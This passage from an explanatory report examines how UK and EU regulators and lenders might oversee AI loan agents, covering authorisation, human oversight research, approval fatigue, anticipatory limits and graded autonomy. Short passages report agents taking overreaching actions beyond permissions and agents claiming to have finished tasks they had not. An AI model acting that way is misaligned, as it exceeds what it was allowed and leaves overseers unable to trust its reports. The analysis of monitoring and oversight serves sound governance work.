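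The customer may also be using an agent to deal with the lender. Suppose she lets her personal agent borrow up to £2,000, and it applies for £5,000. The FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what its owner has allowed it to do and how she can get help if something goes wrong. According to Business Quarter's account of separate FCA guidance, consumers can approve each transaction or let an agent act within set limits. Unless the lender can check the customer's limit, it won't know that her agent has exceeded it.

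### When an agent needs authorisation

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody may carry on a regulated financial activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. A firm holds the authorisation, since software can't. Albu lists activities that may require authorisation when an AI agent carries them out, including payment services, credit broking (helping people find or arrange loans), financial promotions and financial advice. A business that carries on a regulated activity is still subject to the requirement if it calls itself a technology provider.

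Much depends on whose business the agent is doing. For the loan agent and some variations on it, the likely position is:

| What happens | Who probably needs authorisation |
|---|---|
| The agent recommends limits on the lender's own loans | The lender, which already has it |
| The agent sets those limits and pays out | The lender, under the same permission |
| The software firm offers the agent to the public to find and arrange loans from several lenders | The software firm, for credit broking |
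| A personal agent starts payments from a customer's bank account | The agent's supplier or a partner that provides the payment service |

The table suggests that the lender probably needs no new permission when it stops sending cases to an officer and lets the agent pay out, even though this is the most important change in the agent's history. The lender was already authorised to lend, and that authorisation doesn't depend on how much a person takes part. The software firm, by contrast, could need authorisation for a feature that moves no money, such as matching a member of the public with a lender.

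A supplier can also move into regulated services gradually. An app might begin by explaining interest rates, then rank loans and later fill in applications. The FCA plans to keep assessing such products as they change, and says it can intervene when a firm offers regulated services without authorisation. This is more flexible than classifying a product once before release, though the FCA still has to notice the update that makes authorisation necessary.

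### How absolute the duties are

Reed and colleagues argue that enforcement softens outcome duties, which in principle apply whatever the reason for a failure. Regulators publish guidance, and they often state or imply in their enforcement policies that a firm that followed it will only have to fix the problem for the future. In practice, regulators mostly ask firms to set up governance systems, meaning ways to identify risks, add safeguards and watch for failures. These systems can reduce a risk but can't eliminate it, so a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. The duty to achieve a result becomes closer to "due diligence", a higher standard than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

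The wording of the British rules supports this reading. The Consumer Duty refers to foreseeable harm, the FCA's rulebook interprets the Duty by what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm, and senior managers have to take reasonable steps. But Reed and colleagues rely on guidance and enforcement policies and don't count how often firms escaped a penalty, so their argument is stronger evidence of how softening would happen than of how common it is.

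The FCA's insistence that responsibility stays with the firm doesn't contradict them, because it leaves open how much care will count in the firm's favour. Suppose two lenders use similar agents, and each agent makes 200 loans that customers can't afford. One lender had tested complete applications, noticed the problem within a week and refunded the interest. The other found out six months later from complaints. Both are responsible, and neither can blame its supplier, but the FCA might fine the careless lender and ask the careful one only to put things right.

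That flexibility rewards good precautions, but it also means that the harder an agent's behavior is to predict, the more easily a diligent firm can call the harm unforeseeable. With the late payslips, the lender has a decent excuse for the first few weeks. It loses that excuse once the pattern appears in its own figures, because further harm is then foreseeable.

Much therefore depends on whether the lender looks at those figures. Reed and colleagues warn that regulation can discourage lenders from looking, because detailed monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against them. Monitoring done for the FCA might also reveal bias that breaches data protection law or the AI Act. The Consumer Duty partly addresses this by making failure to monitor a breach in itself. But a lender can still choose broad measures, such as average limits, that hide the problem.

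Guidance on AI could move the standard further towards due diligence. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which it updated on 1 December. Lenders needed this guidance, since Reed and colleagues found that uncertainty about regulators' expectations made firms reluctant to build safeguards. Their reasoning also suggests that a lender can cite the guidance in its defence when its agent fails.

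### Permits and Waymo's freeway ban

A regulator has more leverage when a particular system needs its permission to operate. For example, a company that wants to run driverless cars on California's roads needs a state permit and has to specify the conditions the cars can handle, such as types of road and weather.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets.

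California didn't have to wait for an injury or prove that the cars were worse than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That average covers the whole service, so it is a poor guide to how the cars behave at a freeway closure, the situation that worried the state. But if the cars are also safer than human drivers on open freeways, banning them there may lead to more crashes.

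The state could act because it could separate freeways from city streets and withdraw permission for one of them. It could also observe the failure, since driving into a closed road happens in public. Even so, permit regulators rely on companies for much of what they know. When California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in 2023, it accused the company of misrepresenting safety information about a car that had dragged a pedestrian.

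Driving also has a usable standard, since the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Reed and colleagues suggest that agents should likewise perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The lender could test this by giving its agent and its officers the same 1,000 old applications and comparing their decisions with what borrowers later repaid. It would have repayment records only for applicants who got a loan, so it would learn little about wrongful refusals.

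The FCA has some of the leverage over the lender that California has over Waymo. It can restrict an authorised firm's business, so it could require the lender to stop automatic payouts while still allowing the agent to recommend limits. But this would restrict the lender, not the agent, so if 20 lenders use the software firm's product, the FCA may have to deal with each of them, whereas California could deal with Waymo alone. The FCA also can't watch loan decisions as they happen, the way people can watch cars on a public road. Most financial supervision reviews past conduct and relies on what firms report, which is why Mills recommended that the FCA develop its own AI tools to supervise agents.

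### Muse and the firms outside the perimeter

A general-purpose agent may not need a permit that a regulator could withdraw. *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* (Stenlund, 2026) reports, from remarks by the FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, that the FCA asked Meta to test Muse jointly before its British launch and Meta declined. Muse launched anyway. The UK has no general licence for personal agents, so the FCA can ask for a test but cannot withhold approval unless a product's functions require financial authorisation.

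Such a licence would be hard to design. California can list the roads and weather in which a car may drive, but a personal agent might both book holidays and compare mortgages. Nobody knows how to write tests for a permit that covers every possible task. A permit limited to particular actions, such as starting payments or applying for credit, would be more practical, and would be much like the authorisation that financial law already requires.

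Existing law still had some effect on Meta. The company told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch, and after discussions it changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA is also reviewing how Muse works in practice. Consumer law applies to almost any business that sells to the public, so the CMA could act whether or not Muse was a financial product. Firms' cooperation with regulators is uneven across the industry. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the joint letter, which credits some firms with engaging early and constructively but adds that engagement "has not been consistently early or open" across the regulators.

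### Agents that cross sectors

Each sector regulator oversees particular activities, but an agent may combine several of them in one task. If a personal agent reads a customer's email, picks a loan and posts a review of the lender, all four regulators in the forum may have an interest in the task. The forum helps them coordinate but doesn't make any of them responsible for the whole task.

Ofcom reached the limit of its powers when it investigated the social media platform X. According to Reed and colleagues, it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users encountering illegal AI-generated images on the platform. It could not investigate whether the AI system Grok created illegal images when people used it as a standalone service. British online safety law regulates services on which users encounter one another's content, and its drafters had not planned for AI systems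 that generate content themselves.

Loosemore notes that the four regulators concentrate on consumers, and that nobody senior in government had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. An agent that applies for a loan might also request a tax record or claim a benefit. A mistake there could harm someone far more than a bad purchase, and rules designed for shopping may offer no suitable way to correct it.

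### Suppliers and the critical third parties regime

The FCA also has less influence further up the AI supply chain. Its outsourcing rules affect suppliers indirectly, by requiring regulated firms to make the companies they rely on promise to disclose developments that could affect their service, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led technology suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. But they expect suppliers to resist making promises about what an agent will do, because nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to price the risk.

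Since 2025 the UK has also had a regime for critical third parties, suppliers on which the financial system depends. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated companies must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with disruption and rehearse their response to incidents, and regulators review them every year. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year. Mills wants the FCA to ask the government for stronger powers under the regime.

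Designation raises practical problems. Many likely candidates are foreign, and their governments may object, so British regulators plan to work with the companies' home regulators. That is difficult if the home country doesn't regulate the supplier similarly. The FCA and the Bank of England would also have to combine information from suppliers and hundreds of financial firms to spot a shared weakness, such as similar agents all reacting in the same way. Reed and colleagues suspect that only the AI companies employ enough people who could do this, and suggest requiring the companies to do the analysis, which would make the regulators depend on the firms they supervise.

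The regime's purpose is also narrower than its name suggests. It exists to prevent disruptions such as a server failure at the model company that stops 20 lenders from processing applications. If the company's model ran without interruption for years but steered all 20 lenders towards lower limits for people with untidy paperwork, the financial system might remain stable. The FCA could still pursue each lender under the Consumer Duty, but designation would not by itself make the model company accountable for how those borrowers were treated.

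## Human oversight of automated decisions

British financial law makes a lender responsible for what its AI loan agent does, but leaves the lender to work out how to catch bad decisions. The usual solution is human oversight, which means arrangements that let a person understand, watch, correct or stop an AI system.

The idea of human oversight comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which developed around aircraft, radar and power stations. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar work. After half an hour, they missed more of the jumps. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* described how designers automate the routine work that keeps operators in practice, then rely on them to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

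### Levels of automation and the loop

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan's work in the 1970s. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

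When the loan agent only recommends limits, it gathers and analyses information with almost no human involvement, but its choice of limit is at about level 4 or 5. If it pays out the money and the officer only sees a log the next morning, it is at level 7.

Engin objects that such scales put systems into fixed categories, and that a person who keeps the final decision may still rely on analysis she can't inspect. The four functions partly address this objection because they show how much of the analysis the machine does, but not whether the officer has the time or knowledge to disagree with it. An agent can also operate at different levels within a single application, for example by asking permission before emailing an employer but not before searching a database.

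Policy documents usually rely on a simpler distinction, which Bonnie Docherty used in a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the system can't act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human approval or supervision.

These labels leave out how much the person can see, how many decisions she handles and whether she can act in time. The officer who reads the morning log is nominally on the loop, but she can't stop a payment that went out the previous afternoon. She is out of the loop for that loan, although she may still prevent the next bad one.

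### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

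The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* also lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it often misreads scanned statements, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
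| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Remember that a confident recommendation may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 82 is a probability of repayment or a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Raise a £2,000 limit to £5,000 |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt payouts without leaving transfers half finished |

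Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the lender, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

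If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, complying with those rules counts as meeting the monitoring duty. A bank therefore doesn't need a second monitoring system, but it must still appoint competent overseers.

These oversight duties don't require an officer to approve each loan. Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. The duties apply even if nobody complains, unlike the right to human intervention that data protection law gives some applicants. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) cites the Commission's draft guidelines to confirm that adding a reviewer doesn't take the agent out of the high-risk class.

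These duties will apply to credit systems from December 2027, but it is still unclear what will count as effective oversight. Nannini and colleagues expect the technical standard on oversight to cover agents that carry out many steps alone, but it was still a draft when they wrote. In the meantime, firms may settle for weak evidence such as an organisational chart, which shows who is responsible for oversight but not whether that person can do it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams asked for evidence of oversight point to such a chart and assume it is enough.

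### Older research on people and algorithms

Doubts about human oversight predate AI agents. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts the blame for errors to the staff who work with them.

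Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

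The civil servants didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families who claimed childcare benefits. Engin cites the study as showing that nominal oversight often fails to deliver accountability, but the experiments support a narrower claim that people may check advice selectively, and that how selectively they check it seems to depend on what they have recently learned to worry about.

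A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content tended to show gains. Combining the two usually helped when people were better than the AI and usually hurt when the AI was better, because people didn't know when to defer to it.

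The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are outdated as evidence of what AI can do, but the mechanism may matter more now that models are stronger. If the loan agent judges ordinary files better than the officers do, letting the officers change its decisions could make the average decision worse. A lender might still want officers to catch the rare £18,000 misreading, which has little effect on the average.

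### The Commission's experiment with lenders and recruiters

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 and reported the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

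The researchers first had 528 members of the public play applicants. In the lending task, each applicant borrowed a small sum, invested it at a threefold return and chose how much to send back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how applicants would behave. The "generic" model's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, with help from the fair model, the generic model or neither. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

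The researchers warned professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals without AI favoured women, but those with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. They also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

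Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched theirs. Oversight could therefore fail both by letting the AI's bias through and by adding the overseer's own.

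The EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the findings for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a fair reading, with two reservations. Following the discriminatory AI was profitable in the experiment, which may have weakened the warning, though real lenders also reward staff for loans that customers repay. The AI also made only simple predictions about invented deals, so the study resembles the loan agent's second stage, where the agent recommends and an officer decides. The result still raises a problem for Article 14, because the professionals had the kind of awareness that the article relies on, and that awareness didn't protect the applicants.

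### How people approve an agent's actions

A person overseeing an AI agent reviews a stream of requests to open a file, run a command or send a message, rather than one recommendation about one applicant. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant's agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which overreached. People who had to decide on all 18 approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3%. They stopped most of the overreach, but a safeguard with that failure rate is weak for payments.

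The experiment recorded what people approved, but not whether they read the requests first. Some users never see such requests because they have turned them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went through on automatic approval, sometimes because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request told the user too little, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. Since these are all reports of trouble, they can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

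Frequent approval is also poor evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If the lender's officers approve 99% of the agent's requests, a manager could easily conclude from that figure that the agent is reliable and give it more freedom, when the officers may simply have been too busy to check the requests carefully.

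Even people whose job is to check AI sometimes look for shortcuts. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### The arithmetic of reviewing everything

Suppose, as an illustration, that the lender handles 300 loan files a day and the agent takes 40 actions on each. An officer needs 20 seconds to review an action:

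300 files × 40 actions = 12,000 actions a day

12,000 actions × 20 seconds = 240,000 seconds, or about 67 hours

That would take more than eight full-time reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. The lender could probably assess the loans by hand with fewer people.

The work would also be very hard to do well. If 0.1% of the agent's actions are wrong, it takes 12 wrong actions a day. Each reviewer would look at 1,440 actions and should reject only one or two. The task is similar to Mackworth's clock, except that a wrong action may look just like a right one.

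The officers could instead review only actions that are hard to undo, which for this agent means sending money. If 200 of the 300 files end in a payment, reviewing each for 20 seconds would take a little over an hour a day. The lender could use the time it saves for better reviews. Five minutes per payment is enough to compare the payslips with the income the agent recorded. That would take just under 17 hours a day, or about two reviewers.

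But nobody would look at the other 100 files, because a refusal involves no payment. An applicant whom the agent wrongly turned down might suffer more than one who got £200 too much. The lender could add a random sample of 30 refusals a day, which would take another two and a half hours to review. Even then, the officers might miss the pattern of lower limits for people with late payslips, because a £2,000 loan looks equally reasonable on its own whether the borrower's payslips were late or on time.

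### Approval at consequential steps

Still, concentrating oversight on consequential steps is the easiest improvement, and the EU's own advisers support it. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called in a joint statement in November for stronger oversight of deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

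Better approval requests would also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that they show whether the user can undo an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the typical request shows only a raw command on a single line. Fuller presentations, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, appear mainly for file edits. The survey identified only one method claimed to reduce both fatigue and risk, which is to screen actions automatically and interrupt the user only for risky ones. As of May, no product had adopted it.

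Screening actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. The loan agent is allowed to read bank statements and to email employers to confirm a salary. If it reads about an applicant's gambling debts and then mentions them to her employer, two permitted actions have produced a serious breach of privacy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. Before approving the email, the officer would see that it contains information from the bank statements.

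Lenders also have to decide which files are consequential. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied credit lending, considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A freelancer with irregular income may need an officer's attention more than a salaried applicant who wants a larger loan. The lender could begin by sending officers many such files and reduce oversight in stages if the agent proves reliable.

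### Limits set in advance

In September 2026 a group of philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars proposed that human overseers do much of their work before an AI agent acts (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*). They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns reveals some harms too late. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but by the end of the week it has mostly turned away her students, whom she has a duty to supervise.

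Their alternative, anticipatory oversight, starts with a written "normative agenda" that sets the terms on which the agent may act. For the lender, the agenda might contain:

- a purpose, such as lending to creditworthy applicants within one working day
- boundaries, such as a £5,000 maximum and no searches of applicants' social media
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as not penalising people for things their employers control
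- triggers for handing a case to an officer, such as a missing payslip or a sudden fall in one group's limits

Software then has to put the agenda into effect. Training can make the agent more responsive to it, and controls inside or outside the agent can block forbidden actions. Afterwards the officer checks the agent's actions against the agenda, looks for patterns across many files and revises the agenda. It doesn't have to be complete at the start. If nobody thought of late payslips, the first inspection might reveal the problem, and the next version would forbid it.

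This builds on Sheridan's account of a supervisor's work, which consists of planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. People do monitoring worst of these over long periods, so Baum and colleagues have the supervisor put more effort into planning and learning. The supervisor can still intervene, and the agenda determines when the agent must ask for intervention.

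They argue that the approach is compatible with Article 14 and that writing the agenda could be part of the lender's duties under Article 26. The provider would have to build an agent that can follow the agenda, keep readable records and accept changes. They leave open whether a lender that writes its own agenda might modify the system so much that it becomes the provider.

The user-written policies in the overreach experiment, a simple version of limits set in advance, worked poorly. People wrote rules that allowed some actions, banned others and required approval for the rest. They then received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about (66.8%). Their rules automatically allowed another 15. In total, 148 of 245 overreaching actions took place (about 60%), compared with 40% for people who decided on every action.

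This doesn't refute anticipatory oversight, which also requires inspection and revision. And a lender can write better rules than someone setting up an agent for an experiment. The bans stopped 31 overreaching actions, but participants left most of the dangerous actions to be decided later, and then approved them. A lender that writes "ask an officer" for every hard case would have the same weakness.

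Inspection can fail if an officer reads only the agent's account. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so the officer could approve work that never happened. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The lender should therefore compare the agent's account with independent records, such as the bank's list of payments.

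Baum and colleagues recognise that an organisation can have an agenda and a tidy inspection record without having real control. Their account of responsibility covers only one person supervising one or more agents, so it doesn't extend to the lender, an institution where several people share oversight. If an agent can't follow an agenda, or nobody can inspect it properly, they want the organisation to postpone using it where the risks are high. They doubt that current agents meet this standard. Their call for postponement may be their most useful conclusion, because it treats poor oversight as a reason to delay the agent rather than add another reviewer.

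### Training and institutional design

Training can help overseers catch errors, and Article 26 requires it. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre experiment, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's view and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. General lessons about automation bias are unlikely to be enough, since the warning in that study had little effect. An officer needs concrete instructions, such as to check the original payslip whenever the agent's income figure differs from the bank statement by more than 10%.

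Loan officers who oversee an AI agent need to stay in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight depends on. It calls for developers to design agents around overseers' needs and for deployers to adopt procedures that keep people's judgement sharp. A lender could have each officer assess 10 files a week without seeing the agent's answer, which would maintain the officers' skills and give the lender independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

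The lender can measure oversight directly by planting errors, much as airports project images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice. If the lender adds 50 faulty files to the queue over a month and the officers catch 20, it knows that they miss about 60% of errors of that kind. It can then give the officers more time, redesign the screen or stop relying on them to catch that kind of error.

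Green would go further and put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review and reject the plan. A private lender has no equivalent public forum, but its regulator could ask for the same evidence. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly want organisations to monitor outcomes and review overrides, because an officer who corrects the agent may be adding her own bias.

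The incentives a lender gives its officers matter as much as its procedures. If it sets a target of 100 files a day, an officer who stops to investigate one will fall behind. If she must write a justification to overrule the agent, agreeing is always quicker. The lender can reduce that pressure by giving officers time for difficult files and letting any officer suspend payouts without a manager's permission.

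## Trust-based governance and graded autonomy

A loan officer who approves whatever an AI agent recommends relies on it too much, while one who overrules it on a hunch relies on it too little. Supporters of trust-based governance want firms and regulators to work out how much people should rely on a system for a particular task, let them rely on it that much, and revise that judgment as evidence comes in. They count it as a failure both when a bad system harms people and when people refuse a good one.

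In practice, this usually leads to graded autonomy, in which a system starts under close supervision and gets more freedom in steps, each of which depends on its record so far.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Engin defines trust as the willingness of a person, an institution or the public to rely on an AI system's outputs in a given context, and trustworthiness as the degree to which the system's technical characteristics warrant that reliance. Either can exist without the other. Officers may trust an agent that misreads payslips because its summaries are fluent, or ignore an accurate one because the software it replaced was bad.

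The idea of calibrated trust comes from psychology and human-computer interaction, particularly John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper *Trust in Automation*. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust means trust exceeds the system's abilities, which leads people to misuse it. Distrust means trust falls short of those abilities, so people don't use a system that would help them. In a well-known case of overtrust, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket in 1995. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose, and for about 34 hours the officers relied on positions that the equipment was only estimating, which left the ship some 17 miles off course.

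Calibration also has to be specific. Suppose the loan agent judges 97% of salaried applicants correctly but only 80% of freelancers, while an officer gets 90% of both groups right. Four applicants in five are salaried. The lender's results then depend on when the officer follows the agent:

- She always follows it: 93.6% correct
- She never follows it: 90% correct
- She follows it for salaried applicants and decides for herself on freelancers: 95.6% correct

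An officer who knows only that the agent is right about 94% of the time can't get the best result, because she doesn't know where it is weak.

Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers gave it. The agent that lowers limits for people with late payslips might do well on performance, since its loans get repaid, but badly on process.

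Two papers brought these ideas into AI governance. In 2018 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that the public will trust robots and AI only if the organisations behind them govern themselves well and openly. They cited passenger aviation, where strict safety certification and public accident investigations support people's confidence in flying. In 2020 Ehsan Toreini and colleagues started from the qualities that make people trust one another, such as ability, benevolence and integrity, and identified four technical properties of machine learning that could support them, namely fairness, explainability, auditability and safety. Neither paper specifies what a lender must do before its agent may pay out money.

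### Three dimensions and the loan agent

Engin's Human-AI Governance framework describes a deployment along three dimensions: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human involvement) and accountability (who answers for the outcome). A system can have process autonomy without solution autonomy, as when a scorecard with fixed rules runs all night without supervision.

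| What the loan agent does | Decision authority | Process autonomy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | The customer decides what to do with the answer | High, within a narrow task | The lender, for wrong information |
| Recommends a limit | The officer on paper, and partly the agent if officers rarely disagree | High while it builds the file, then it waits for approval | The lender, with a named officer behind each decision |
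| Sets the limit and pays out | The agent, in ordinary cases | High from application to payment | Still the lender, but errors are harder to trace to a person |

The agent's authority changes most when it moves from recommending to paying, but it already had considerable process autonomy as a chatbot. Engin expects such uneven patterns. For example, many financial firms let AI systems search for fraud with little supervision but tightly limit what the systems may decide.

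Accountability fits the scheme less well, because Engin's diagram runs from "human-dominant" to "AI-dominant" on all three dimensions and accountability can't move to the AI loan agent. The dimension is more useful as a measure of how widely responsibility is spread among the lender, the software firm and the model company.

The positions lie on a continuum, but at certain thresholds the existing safeguards stop working and the organisation needs different ones. When the agent starts to decide rather than recommend, it crosses what Engin calls the information-to-authority threshold, and the lender needs explicit limits on the agent's authority, audits of its decisions and a way for people to intervene. When the agent handles too many cases for people to check them all, it crosses the verification-to-delegation threshold. The lender then needs a valid sampling method, benchmarks that justify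 checking only a sample, and triggers for a full review.

Other thresholds concern what people can understand. Once nobody can follow how the agent decides on a limit, the lender has to judge it by results. If customers' personal agents begin to negotiate with it, the lender has to test how the agents behave together. Engin also describes a point at which many routine decisions add up to a strategy nobody chose, and gives predictive policing as the example. The late payslips are a small example, because each limit is an ordinary decision but together the limits amount to a lending policy.

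Engin doesn't treat more autonomy as progress, and stresses that organisations also return to less autonomy. Several social media platforms restored human moderators after their automated systems wrongly removed too much content, and hospitals scaled back automated sepsis alerts when staff became tired of them.

The framework could also fill a gap in the AI Act. The loan agent stays in the same risk class when it moves from recommending to paying, so the software firm can't tell from the class alone what to change. Engin suggests scaling the Act's duties within each class, with more monitoring during operation for systems with high process autonomy and stronger oversight for those with more decision authority.

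### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah is an example of graded autonomy. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, issue first prescriptions for acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't offer oral drugs or cover severe acne.

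ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages the company announced. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. The system then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or escalated by the system. ASCO AI in Oncology reports more frequent reviews, daily in the second stage and weekly for the samples.

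To move up a stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

In the pilot, the AI can prescribe alone after 100 patients, but physicians keep checking every case until much later. If it starts to make mistakes once it prescribes alone, they have a chance to find each one within about a week. The lender has no such period of full checking, because it stopped approving loans itself and stopped checking every file on the same day.

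### What a clean record proves

Suppose the first 100 patients have no serious adverse events. If the true rate of such events is p, and cases are independent, the chance of getting n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean cases the upper bound is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. Higher rates are possible, but they would make a clean record very unlikely. Lower rates remain quite plausible. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 cases without an incident.

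Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on the harm and the number of cases. For acne creams, where serious harm is rare, it may be acceptable as a starting point, although it would allow 60 serious events among 10,000 patients. If the lender handles 300 applications a day, an error rate of 0.6% means nearly two wrong decisions daily. The lender would need 30,000 cases without an error, or 100 days of applications, to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

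The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). For example, if officers who catch 40% of planted errors review 100 real files and find nothing wrong, the bound rises from 3% to 7.5%.

Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the pilot's 95% agreement target, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two competent doctors may choose different creams for the same patient. Agreement doesn't prove the AI was right either, because physicians who see its prescription before deciding for themselves may accept a treatment they would not have chosen.

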